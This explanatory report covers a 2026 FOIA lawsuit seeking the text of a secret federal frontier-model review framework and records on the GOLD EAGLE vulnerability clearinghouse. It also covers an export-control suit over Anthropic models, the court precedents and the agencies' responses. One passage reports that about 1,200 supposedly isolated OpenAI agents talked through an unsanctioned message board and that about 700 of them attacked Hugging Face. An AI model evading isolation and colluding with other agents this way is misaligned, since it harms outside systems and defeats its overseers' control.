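Axios reports that OpenAI called the government's reviews of its model unsustainable. The published accounts do not show what officials tested between the limited launch and the general release, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

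### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, brought the first court challenge to the June directive. It sued on 23 June in the Washington district court where Protect Democracy later filed its case. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The company describes the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026).

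According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the directive exceeded what the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act allow. It also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts can strike down unlawful or arbitrary agency decisions. It asked the judge to cancel the directive and to block its enforcement in the meantime. Legion maintained that no existing export-control category covers access to a cloud-hosted model, which bears on what law allows the government's reviews.

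Legion also had to show that the government, not Anthropic, had caused its loss. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes Legion's argument that Anthropic had "complied with the government's command under threat of enforcement consequences". The Canadian developers made this argument easier because Lutnick's letter plainly covered Legion's staff in Canada, though it did not require Anthropic to cut off the American staff.

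The government had not responded in court by 24 June, and the Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately comment to reporters. Six days later Lutnick withdrew the controls. Legion then dropped the suit, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case had been about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning". That question is still unanswered. A court can sometimes keep hearing a case after the government backs down if officials might do the same thing again, and Lutnick had expressly kept that option. But Legion had regained access and had little reason to keep paying for the lawsuit.

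Anthropic did not join the case. On 12 June it had said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process set out in statute, and that the directive fell short of that. When Legion sued, Anthropic pointed reporters to an earlier statement saying it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. The company was already suing the government over the Pentagon's label, so it was willing to litigate, but it probably expected negotiation to bring its models back sooner.

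### Releases since August

Protect Democracy's argument for urgency assumes that the government is now applying the finished framework to one model after another. In the introduction to its complaint, the group states as fact that new frontier models "are moving through the secret review process now". Later, it says only "on information and belief" that each new release is an occasion to apply the framework, and it gives no example there.

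Neither that allegation nor the reporting on the June cases shows which models released since August went through the framework, how long any review took, or whether a review delayed or narrowed a release. Reviews may have taken place even though the allegation gives no example. The best places to check are the companies' release announcements and their system cards, the technical reports that developers publish with new models.

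Anthropic promised to work with the government on future models, OpenAI said it wanted a repeatable process, and the companies at the August briefing reportedly agreed to the arrangement. At least one of Anthropic and OpenAI has probably since shown officials a new model before releasing it.

The claim that *each* new release goes through the framework is harder to accept, because the framework is voluntary and reportedly leaves out open models. Companies were also still unsure in September how to approach the government, so some reviews may have been informal arrangements like OpenAI's in June. In that case, even the companies would have difficulty saying whether a model had gone through "the framework".

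### How voluntary is participation?

No published rule requires a developer to submit a model for review. The best evidence that a company might face consequences for refusing is July testimony by Kessler, who runs BIS. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler said the industry had now learned that BIS has "tools at our disposal" for restricting models whose developers ignore the process in Trump's order.

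He stopped short of saying that BIS would act against a model merely because its developer had skipped the review, and the June directive at least claimed a specific danger. But a developer cannot know in advance what officials will consider dangerous. Nineteen days without its main public model would be expensive for any company, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. OpenAI was free to refuse when the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6, but it had just watched what the government could do to Anthropic, whose models had already been offline for up to two weeks.

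Anthropic's case also shows that cooperating with the government does not guarantee that a developer avoids export controls. The company tested Fable 5 with the government before releasing it, but BIS still imposed controls three days after the launch. A developer might conclude that review offers little protection, or that it should do whatever officials ask because good relations could help if something goes wrong later. The commitments Anthropic made to get its models back suggest that it drew the second conclusion.

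Developers have their own reasons to take part. Government testers may find dangerous flaws that a company missed, and a company whose model was reviewed is in a better position if someone later misuses it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they want some kind of regular process. Developers' cooperation therefore does not by itself prove that the government forced them to take part.

BIS's leverage is also limited. Its June letter restricted access by foreigners, and Americans lost access to the models only because Anthropic could not tell them from foreigners. A developer that could verify its users' nationality might keep serving American customers, although it would still lose its foreign customers and its foreign employees' help. A court might also decide that BIS never had the power to impose such a restriction.

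Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That is almost literally true for Anthropic between 12 and 30 June, when the company needed a licence to let any foreigner use its models. It is less exact for OpenAI, which needed no licence and released GPT-5.6 to everyone within two weeks. The review appears to be legally voluntary but hard to refuse for a company whose model worries officials. The evidence is limited, though, because it covers only two companies in one month, and both cooperated. A better test would be whether BIS sent a letter to a developer that declined the review and released a covered frontier model anyway.

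## What is GOLD EAGLE, and why is it part of the case?

GOLD EAGLE, the order's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, collects reports of flaws that let hackers break into computer systems. The White House has published little about how it works. Three of the six categories of records that Protect Democracy requested in August concern GOLD EAGLE. They cover the terms on which companies take part, the companies' names and the legal authority for the programme.

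The clearinghouse also helps explain why the Treasury is a defendant. Section 2(d) of the order directed the Treasury secretary to set it up with the National Cyber Director, the secretaries of war and homeland security, and the directors of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The law firm Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* gives this list, which does not include BIS or OSTP. The Treasury and ONCD are therefore the defendants most likely to hold these records.

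### What section 2(d) called for

Trump gave the officials 30 days to form the clearinghouse "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure". It was supposed to stop different teams from scanning the same software, confirm that the flaws they found were real, and get the most urgent ones fixed. The deadline was 2 July. The White House (2026) announced GOLD EAGLE on 14 July and said it had already begun receiving and ranking vulnerabilities.

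AI models now find flaws faster than people can repair them. Much of the repair work falls to volunteers who maintain open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. (This is ordinary software, not the open-weight AI models that the review framework reportedly leaves out.) CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes how hackers exploited Log4j, a small open-source logging tool, in 2021. Government and industry needed months to find and fix the affected systems. According to Cybersecurity Dive, hackers can now use AI to write an attack on a newly discovered flaw within minutes, while the security firm Mandiant found in March that patches arrived an average of seven days after attacks.

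### From a reported flaw to a repair

Officials described the process to reporters on the day of the launch. Based on The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* and Cybersecurity Dive, it should work roughly like this:

1. Companies, researchers and officials scan important software with AI models, including closed ones such as Anthropic's Mythos. The clearinghouse coordinates them so that they don't all scan the same code.
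2. Whoever finds a flaw reports it through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a platform that the government operates with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Some news reports misspell it as VINTS.
3. The clearinghouse checks that the flaw is real and removes duplicate reports.
4. Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws are most urgent and work on fixes.
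5. The clearinghouse distributes the fixes to the organisations that use the software.

In July the administrators were still building a way to share information about vulnerabilities without leaking it. This is difficult because a list of unrepaired flaws is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. GOLD EAGLE also can't force anyone to repair a flaw. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as mainly a coordination mechanism.

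It was unclear at first who could use the system. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch that anyone would be able to submit a report. *Gold Eagle Initiative*, by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, later found that GOLD EAGLE was not yet available to the public and might be limited to certain users.

On 14 August the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a fact sheet describing GOLD EAGLE as "a software capability" for taking in, validating and deduplicating reports that people produce with AI. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) concludes that the administration had substantially narrowed the programme, from a broad coordination system to a filter for reports going into VINCE. That may be right, but the fact sheet could also describe only the part that was ready. The agency still said that the clearinghouse would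 strengthen critical infrastructure, and the reporting does not show that officials dropped the work on repairs.

### Who takes part, and on what terms

The White House referred to "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies" without naming any, and KRDO reports that it declined to identify them. Anthropic has said that it would participate. Officials' plan to use its Mythos model suggests the same, though using a company's model is different from having the company share what it knows.

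No terms of participation are public either. Participation is voluntary. According to SC Media, the administration did not specify which agency would run the clearinghouse from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Mintz's *AI* (2026), a law firm's monthly client report, described the terms in August as still unsettled and said companies had an early chance to influence them. If so, final terms may not have existed when Protect Democracy sent its request that month.

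The White House said the clearinghouse uses "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government", but did not say which legal authorities.

### Doubts about the Treasury, money and capacity

A month after the launch, several security experts told Cybersecurity Dive that they objected to the Treasury leading the programme. Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and co-wrote an international standard on disclosing vulnerabilities, said the work depends on trust that researchers and software makers have built up with other bodies over decades. She said the Treasury "has neither the coordination mission nor those relationships". Alex Stamos, security chief at the software firm Corridor, pointed out that Congress had given the job of raising awareness of vulnerabilities to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which Trump then cut back. Stamos would rebuild that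 agency instead. One argument in favour of the Treasury's leadership is that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos.

Capacity may be a more serious problem. Reports that get through VINCE's automated sorting go to the CERT Coordination Center, a team at the Software Engineering Institute that can warn a developer privately before a flaw becomes public. Moussouris said the centre lacked the funding for enough analysts to handle a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. This worry is more plausible because the White House has promised to rely on existing resources.

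Moussouris also warned that storing so many unpatched flaws in one place would give hackers a single target more valuable than any one software company. A smaller clearinghouse would attract hackers less, but it would also collect fewer flaws, and most people who find flaws will probably keep reporting them directly to the developer anyway.

Some critics see no need for the government's clearinghouse because industry has started its own. The Linux Foundation runs one called Akrites with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, and the security company Chainguard runs another, Athena, with partners including JPMorgan Chase. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026), published before the government's clearinghouse launched, argued that private disclosure under shared norms works better than a state-run system. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, was more positive, calling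 it "a really important role for the government" to tell people about a vulnerability and what to do about it.

The government has answered only some of these complaints. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in its fact sheet that it was helping to run the clearinghouse, which partly answers the complaint about the Treasury's inexperience. An official named Costello told GovCIO Media & Research, in *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, that GOLD EAGLE would "level the playing field" by sharing what AI models discover with the wider security community. A spokesman for the Software Engineering Institute explained how VINCE would sort reports. None of these replies addresses the shortage of analysts.

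### What CISA 2015 does for companies

A company that shares information about a security flaw takes a legal risk, because the information might show that its own systems were insecure, and because competitors who exchange information can be accused of breaking antitrust law. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by sharing information about vulnerabilities with GOLD EAGLE.

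The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) reduces that risk. It is separate from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is also called CISA. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), the law protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the federal government or each other. The protection covers only the sharing, so if a bank knows about a flaw, leaves it open and loses customers' data, the customers can still sue.

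Congress wrote the statute before anyone was using AI to find vulnerabilities on this scale. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI. He would still like Congress to add newer threats to them, such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers without permission.

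In its complaint, Protect Democracy argues that these protections "are not a grant of authority to establish or operate the clearinghouse". A statute that protects companies when they submit reports doesn't establish which department may collect those reports or spend money sorting them. The government may well have that authority from another source, since a voluntary programme needs less legal support than a mandatory one. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency already has a role in handling vulnerabilities. It is less clear which law lets the Treasury lead, and the requested records might show what legal basis the government's lawyers had in mind.

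At the launch, a senior White House official said that CISA 2015 made GOLD EAGLE possible and urged Congress to renew the law. "Without that reauthorization, this effort is fundamentally challenged," the official told reporters. This does not contradict Protect Democracy's argument, because the official most likely meant that companies would stop sharing information without the law's protections, not that the law created the programme.

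The official was also lobbying for renewal, so had a reason to put it strongly. Daniel had not seen "too much change" in information sharing during the year without a long-term renewal, although he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining. That would hurt GOLD EAGLE more than an established group like his, because a new clearinghouse has to recruit its participants.

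### Are the protections in force?

As of early December 2026, the protections are in force, but they expire on 11 December unless Congress acts. The statute originally had a ten-year term, and Congress has repeatedly extended it for short periods since that term ended. The government now also cites the statute as a reason to withhold records.

| Period | In force? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 30 September 2025 | Yes | Original ten-year term |
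| October to mid-November 2025 | No | Lapsed for about six weeks, during a government shutdown |
| Mid-November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | Yes | Short extension |
| A few days around the start of February 2026 | No | Extension ran out before Congress passed the next one |
| February to 30 September 2026 | Yes | Extension in the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026 |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | Yes | Extension in a stopgap funding law |

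Protect Democracy mentions only the autumn 2025 lapse in its complaint, but Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts two. The second was evidently the short gap before the February extension.

When Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, it argued for speed because the protections were due to end on 30 September. The Senate had passed a funding bill that extended them to 11 December, while the House had passed one that did not extend them. The House then accepted the Senate's version, as The IT Nerd reported in *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (2026). The extension was in effect by November, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

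Members of both parties support a longer renewal, and the administration wants ten years. The House included a ten-year extension in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate's version has no extension. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the House's provision (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

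The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He wants any long renewal to include limits on officials who press social media companies to remove posts. He objects to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's work on online content under President Biden. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the agency with the statute. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January. Paul will then lose the chair. Peters is retiring, but Maggie Hassan, the next most senior Democrat, co-sponsored his bill for a ten-year renewal.

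That change comes too late for the December deadline. If Congress misses it, GOLD EAGLE could keep taking reports because sharing them would still be legal, but companies would have less protection if sued for it. During the 2025 shutdown, Peters proposed a bill that would have restored the protections retroactively to cover companies that kept sharing during the lapse.

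## What did Protect Democracy ask for, and why did it say it could not wait?

On 7 August Protect Democracy asked all four agencies for the same six categories of records. Three weeks later it asked the court to make the agencies finish searching by 15 September and hand over everything not exempt by 30 September. It argued that Congress, California's legislature, investors and businesses were about to make decisions that the records should inform.

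### The six categories

The categories come from Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) and keep its numbering.

| | The framework | GOLD EAGLE |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 1. The complete text | 4. Records identifying the terms on which companies take part |
| Companies | 2. Records identifying companies that take part, or that officials invited or considered | 5. The same |
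| Legal authority | 3. Records identifying the statute or other authority for it | 6. The same |

The group also asked for records of how each agency handled the request, such as the search terms the agency used. It asked the agencies to waive their fees, and offered to pay up to $100 if they refused.

Protect Democracy's request is narrow by FOIA standards, and its first category is a single document. The narrow scope made the group's demand for speed more reasonable. However, none of the categories covers the June directive to Anthropic or the government's arrangement with OpenAI, although the group cites both as reasons for concern.

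The list does not mention "trusted partners" either. A bank with early access to a model arguably counts as a company taking part in the framework, but a British government laboratory is not a company. Officials seem to have read the request broadly, since ONCD's October index includes emails about which partners the government had cleared.

Protect Democracy said in its complaint that it was not seeking classified benchmarks or thresholds, so the case did not involve the records that judges are least willing to release. The government could still claim later that the framework's text was itself classified.

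### How the agencies responded before the suit

El-Mallawany (2026), in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany*, attached the group's correspondence with the agencies. She is the Protect Democracy lawyer who signed the requests.

ONCD gave the request a tracking number and promised to release any non-exempt records "immediately" after its review, but set no date for finishing. Its letter said the review would take longer than the ordinary 20 working days and did not mention expedited processing or the fee waiver. Protect Democracy reasonably took this as a refusal to expedite, though it did not need that reading because ONCD had also missed the 10-day deadline for deciding whether to expedite. ONCD had not answered the group's appeal by 1 September.

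BIS and the Treasury did not even acknowledge the requests. For BIS, the group had only an automatic confirmation from the government's FOIA website.

OSTP's FOIA office would not accept a request sent as an attachment and asked the group to paste the text into an email. Protect Democracy did so eight days later, at 11:09 p.m. on 25 August. The delay was a little awkward for a group claiming urgency, and it made the claim against OSTP the weakest of the four when the suit began. OSTP was nonetheless handing over pages by mid-September.

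A group much friendlier to the administration had already gone to court over a records request to ONCD. In December 2025 America First Legal, a conservative group that Trump's adviser Stephen Miller founded, asked ONCD for records of its dealings with organisations that study or campaign against online hate and disinformation. America First Legal (2026) named the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, among others, and asked for any communications about suppressing speech. By 19 February it was suing Sean Cairncross, ONCD's head, and Russell Vought, the White House budget director, in the same Washington court to make them comply with FOIA.

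ONCD had evidently not satisfied that group within about two months. This makes a lack of resources, the reason ONCD gave Protect Democracy, a somewhat more believable explanation than political hostility. But Protect Democracy's request was easier to answer. The other group's request meant finding years of emails with a dozen organisations, whereas Protect Democracy asked for a finished framework that officials had shown to AI companies three days earlier.

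### What the group had to prove

Protect Democracy conceded in its memorandum that preliminary injunctions are "not common in FOIA litigation". The judge weighs four factors:

- whether the plaintiff is likely to win;
- whether it would suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- whether the order would substantially injure anyone else;
- whether the order would serve the public interest.

To show that it was likely to win, the group had to establish that FOIA entitled it to expedited processing. Two earlier rulings supported its claim to be mainly a disseminator of information, and El-Mallawany added that its newsletter had more than 48,000 subscribers. Showing an "urgency to inform the public" about government activity was harder.

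The test for urgency comes from *Al-Fayed v. CIA*, a 2001 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington. A judge asks three questions:

1. Does the request concern a matter of current exigency to the American public?
2. Would a delayed response compromise a significant recognised interest?
3. Does the request concern federal government activity?

The answer to the third question is plainly yes. On the first, judges often look at how much press coverage a subject is getting, and the framework had plenty. Protect Democracy also quoted the administration's claims, such as defence secretary Pete Hegseth's description of GOLD EAGLE as "the vanguard of America's cyber defense". The group devoted most of its argument to the second question.

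The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, also expedites requests about matters of exceptional media interest that raise questions about the government's integrity. In August the group had cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Trump took a close personal interest in how much companies donated to his political causes. The group suggested that donations might affect which AI companies got favourable treatment, but offered no evidence that they had. In the memorandum it mentioned the Commerce rule only in footnotes.

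Protect Democracy argued that delay would cause irreparable harm because public debates cannot be "restarted or wound back" once the relevant records arrive. It admitted that an order might harm other requesters by putting its request ahead of theirs, but relied on a 2020 ruling about census records in which the judge had accepted such "line-cutting" because the circumstances were extraordinary. Moving the request up would be a real burden for an office as thinly staffed as ONCD says it is, but a request centred on one short document should not delay the others for long.

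The dates in Protect Democracy's proposed order were quite lenient by FOIA's formal timeline. The ordinary period for three of the agencies to decide what to release ended on 4 September, and an agency should normally produce the records within days or a few weeks of that decision. But almost no FOIA requester gets records that fast.

### Congress and the 30 September deadline

Protect Democracy's first argument for urgency was that CISA 2015's protections for companies would expire on 30 September. Congress could renew them, rewrite them to deal with AI or let them lapse, and the group argued that lawmakers could not choose sensibly without knowing how GOLD EAGLE worked.

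When the group filed, its own lawyers told the judge that the House was expected to pass a stopgap that week extending the protections into December. They argued that a December deadline was urgent too. That is reasonable, but it does not explain why the records had to arrive by 30 September.

A more basic weakness is that this argument covers only half the request. The expiry could justify speeding up the three categories on GOLD EAGLE, but hardly the three on the framework, which were the main point of the lawsuit. Someone who read the framework's full text would learn little about whether to protect a bank that reports a software flaw.

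Even for GOLD EAGLE, the connection is looser than Protect Democracy suggests. CISA 2015 is eleven years older than the clearinghouse and protects much information sharing unrelated to it. But the administration had used GOLD EAGLE to lobby Congress for the law, so it could not easily claim that details of the programme were irrelevant to Congress's decision.

### New models and the Hugging Face attack

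Second, the group argued that companies release frontier models every few weeks or months, and that officials apply the secret rules to each one. By the time an ordinary FOIA case ended, officials would have made several rounds of decisions.

Protect Democracy argued that information about the framework could go stale "within weeks". If officials were reviewing each new release, which is uncertain, that argument seems partly right. It seems wrong about the text of the rules, because rules that still apply next month will still be worth reading. It is more convincing about the trusted partners' names, since a partner's advantage over its competitors lasts only until the model's general release. People who learn the rules late also lose the chance to object before a particular decision.

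This argument isn't tied to a specific date, so it would have been just as strong in January as in September. A judge could conclude either that there was no deadline to enforce or that every week of delay did some harm.

The memorandum also cites the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which the complaint treats as a third ground. On 26 August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research published an investigation of the attack. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI published its own 37-page report the same day.

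Protect Democracy contrasted this openness with the government's silence. It argued that companies and independent evaluators were working out how to prevent another such attack without knowing whether the government's review tested for this kind of behaviour. The attack is a good reason to want to know what the review covers, but it is a weaker argument for an injunction, because it did not create a date after which that information would be useless.

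### Senator Becker and California's Senate Bill 813

The third argument was about people outside the federal government who were making decisions. Protect Democracy supported it with sworn declarations from a state senator, two investors, a software founder and a journalist.

California offered the clearest deadline. *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (Becker, 2026) described Senate Bill 813, which Becker had voted for. The bill would create a California AI Standards and Safety Commission and a process for designating independent organisations to check AI systems against safety standards. Certification would be voluntary for developers, like the federal scheme. But legislators had drafted the bill in public, publishing every version and removing a liability provision after consumer advocates objected.

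Becker said that secrecy hindered this work. SB 813 could cover cybersecurity and models' ability to act on their own, which the federal review might also cover. Legislators had to decide whether to follow the federal approach, add to it or depart from it, but Becker said "the Legislature cannot harmonize with what it cannot see". They also faced possible claims that federal policy overrides state AI laws, even though the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against a moratorium on such laws.

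He signed the declaration on 30 August, when the bill was still awaiting final votes. Protect Democracy filed it on 1 September. California's constitution bars the legislature from passing most bills on or after that date in an even-numbered year. The deadline for an ordinary vote had therefore passed the night before the group's lawyers told the judge that SB 813 was "presently" before the legislature and would face final votes.

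It is not clear from the motion papers whether the bill passed, because Becker signed too early to know. If it passed, the governor had until 30 September to sign or veto it, and records produced that day would have been of little help to him. If it did not, it could not become law that session. Even records produced on 4 September, when FOIA's ordinary 20 working days ended, would have come too late for the legislators. They could have had the records in time only if the request for expedition had been granted quickly in August.

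Becker's second argument still applies even though the date was missed. He wrote that the records would also matter after the session, when the state began to implement any new safety rules and consider changing them. That is a good reason for a judge to order the records released soon, but not by a specific date.

### The investors

In *Declaration of Tom Chavez*, Chavez (2026) argued that secret rules give a founder no specification to build to. He is a founding partner of super{set}, a San Francisco firm that starts and funds AI companies. He also argued that secrecy favours established companies, because startups "do not have government-relations departments or seats at undisclosed tables". He did not object to regulation as such. His earlier companies had operated under demanding privacy laws in Europe and the United States, and some of his businesses existed because other firms needed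 help complying with published rules.

Griff Bohm, a partner at Juniper Ventures, made a similar argument, which Protect Democracy quotes at length. He supports having companies submit models for review before release, but argues that investors can price in a burdensome rule only if they know what it is. Juniper backs companies that test AI systems and certify their safety, and DNV, a Norwegian certification and risk-management company, has invested in one of its funds. Such companies would have a use for a published federal standard, so Bohm has a commercial interest in disclosure. But his support for the review makes it harder to dismiss the lawsuit as an attack on safety testing.

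Both investors said they could not wait. Chavez was "on the cusp" of financing two new companies, and Bohm said that decisions in his field take days or weeks and that nobody can reprice a finished deal. Neither gave a closing date in the passages that the group relied on. It is also unclear how much they would learn from the framework. Chavez's firm had launched software that sends each task to the most suitable AI model, and he complained that secrecy since June had severely hampered it. He said that such software depends on understanding the models' benchmarks and performance. The framework may describe how officials review a model without revealing how well the model performs.

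### Legion LegalTech's founder

*Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026) describes harm that had already happened. Rothrock runs Legion LegalTech, the software company that sued over the June directive. He was using Fable 5 on four large projects when he discovered it was gone. By his count, Legion spent eighteen days without its best development model. Legion had not yet launched a product that depended on Fable 5. If it had, that product would have gone offline too.

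Since then, Rothrock wrote, choosing a model has been "a bet placed blind". Legion tunes its software to each model's behaviour, so switching models sets development back by weeks. He was considering moving engineers from product work to building backups, which would be worthwhile only if another sudden suspension was likely. Legion has developers in Canada, so he also wanted to know whether the framework restricts access by nationality.

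Protect Democracy's request might not resolve the most important of these questions. Its six categories do not cover BIS's criteria for the June directive, and BIS might still be able to suspend a model without notice even if the framework promised otherwise.

Rothrock also wrote that about a hundred approved organisations reportedly receive covered models before release. That figure seems to come not from the framework but from the list of organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 in June, after its launch. The group's lawyers repeated his statement in the memorandum.

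His own experience with FOIA is better evidence for the motion, because it shows that Protect Democracy's fear of a long wait was realistic. In mid-June he sent several agencies requests about the export restrictions and asked them to expedite. The first agency to answer took 58 days to deny expedited processing, and some had not replied by the end of August.

All the business testimony faces a legal difficulty, because the irreparable harm has to be the plaintiff's own and Protect Democracy does not build software or invest in startups. A judge could consider the businesses' losses when weighing the public interest, or as part of the "significant recognised interest" in the *Al-Fayed* test. But the purpose of expediting FOIA requests is to inform the public, and helping companies plan their products is at most a by-product.

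### The journalist

The declaration closest to FOIA's purpose came from the editor of Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit news site. *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (Hendrix, 2026) said that reporters covering the framework had to rely on officials' descriptions, anonymous sources and inference. They could not check an official's statement against the text or tell readers which companies were taking part. Hendrix wanted to investigate whether access had favoured government insiders or donors. He said he was not asserting that it had, only that journalists could not find out.

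Hendrix promised to report on the records promptly, saying this would be useful during the debate over CISA 2015, during the upcoming model releases, and in the framework's early phase, when criticism could still influence how officials put it into practice.

That last point is probably the group's best argument about timing, although its lawyers said little about it. It applies directly to the framework, unlike the expiry of CISA 2015. It also fits the later evidence. On 9 September a White House official said that the administration was still working with industry on implementation. That work had no fixed end date but would eventually finish, and in the meantime only companies could comment, because officials had shown them the text.

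### What judges had done in similar cases

Protect Democracy cited at least half a dozen injunctions from the Washington district court. In most of them, the judge could point to an event with a date. The court had ordered faster release of records about the census before the count ended, about Ukraine during President Trump's first impeachment, and about White House visitors before the 2006 midterm elections.

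Two of the precedents resemble this case more closely. In one, *Leadership Conference on Civil Rights v. Gonzales*, a judge in 2005 ordered faster processing of Justice Department records on election-related civil rights violations because parts of the Voting Rights Act were due to expire in August 2007, more than a year and a half later. By that standard, 11 December was close enough. But the records in that case concerned the enforcement of voting rights, which was also the subject of the law up for renewal. Protect Democracy can claim a similar connection only for GOLD EAGLE.

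The other is a 2006 case that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) brought against the Justice Department. EPIC wanted the legal justification for President George W. Bush's warrantless wiretapping programme while Congress was holding hearings on it. Here too, the public knew that a programme existed but had not seen the government's full legal reasoning, and the debate had no single deadline. The judge granted the injunction and presumed that an agency should finish an expedited request within 20 working days unless it showed why it could not.

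EPIC was less successful in a later surveillance case in the same court. It had asked the Justice Department for reports on the government's use of devices that record which numbers a phone calls. The department agreed to expedite the request but did not deliver the reports in time. In 2014 Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson, now on the Supreme Court, denied EPIC an injunction. She held that FOIA requires an agency to process an expedited request "as soon as practicable", not necessarily within 20 days, and that EPIC had not shown irreparable harm. On her reading, Protect Democracy could establish that its request should be expedited and still not get a deadline for the records.

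In *Al-Fayed*, the appeals court held that Mohamed Al-Fayed was not entitled to expedited processing of his request for records connected with the deaths of his son Dodi and Princess Diana. The events were already years old, and the court saw little sign that the American public was following the particular story he was pursuing. Protect Democracy has a much stronger case on both points, since it asked for the framework within a week of its completion and the press was covering it heavily.

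The group also took its main quotation on irreparable harm from a case that the plaintiff lost. In 2017 EPIC sued President Trump's commission on election integrity. The judge wrote that withholding information about an "ongoing and highly public matter" can be irreparable harm in itself, but she denied the injunction on other grounds. The quotation fairly states her view, though it is weaker support than an order that made an agency release records.

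On these precedents, Protect Democracy had a good chance of an order to expedite, at least against the three agencies whose 10 days had run out. A production date of 30 September was harder to justify, because Congress was about to postpone the deadline it was based on, California's votes were over, and the other reasons for hurrying would have applied equally a month later.

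## How did the government answer?

The government first answered in mid-September, when OSTP released 132 heavily blacked-out pages. On 30 October, ONCD refused to release any part of 30 more records. Whether the October refusal broke a promise depends on the terms of an agreement that Protect Democracy and the government's lawyers reached between those dates.

### The status report of 15 September

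The certified searches that Protect Democracy had wanted by 15 September did not arrive. Instead, the two sides filed a joint status report that day in which the group narrowed its request. Bot Mutiny lists the four remaining categories:

1. the text of the framework;
2. records given to AI companies that disclose the terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE;
3. the documents identifying the trusted partners under the framework;
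4. records identifying the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE.

The group lost nothing by merging the two August categories on legal authority, but its other changes narrowed the request. It stopped asking which AI developers take part in the framework and which companies take part in GOLD EAGLE. It also limited its request for GOLD EAGLE's terms to records that officials had given to AI companies, which leaves out terms officials offered only to banks or utilities.

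The group also expressly named the trusted partners for the first time. That explains why ONCD's October index consists mostly of emails about them, even if officials had not read the August request broadly.

Protect Democracy may have shortened its list of requested records because OSTP's pages were uninformative. Agencies often black out internal discussions, so it made sense to focus on a finished document and on records that officials had already shared with companies. The shorter list also gave the agencies less reason to say they needed more time.

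### Did the government promise to release the records?

The Information reports that the administration declined to produce key documents "despite an agreement struck in September". The other public evidence suggests that this agreement was more modest than a promise to hand over the framework, though the wording could mean that officials made such a promise and broke it.

On 15 September Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer, told Marcus that she expected to "reach agreement on a production schedule very soon". In a FOIA case, a production schedule sets dates by which an agency will process records and hand over whatever is not exempt. ONCD could still claim exemptions under such a schedule. It had told Protect Democracy in August that it would release records "subject to FOIA Exemptions", and the group had asked the judge only for non-exempt records.

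The government therefore most likely agreed to search for the four categories and respond by a certain date. That date may have been 30 October, since ONCD answered for all four defendants at once and had an index ready. Bot Mutiny's account of the status report doesn't mention a deadline or a promise to release anything. Protect Democracy could still feel misled if it had dropped part of its request in the hope of getting the rest, but nothing public shows that the government broke a commitment to release the framework.

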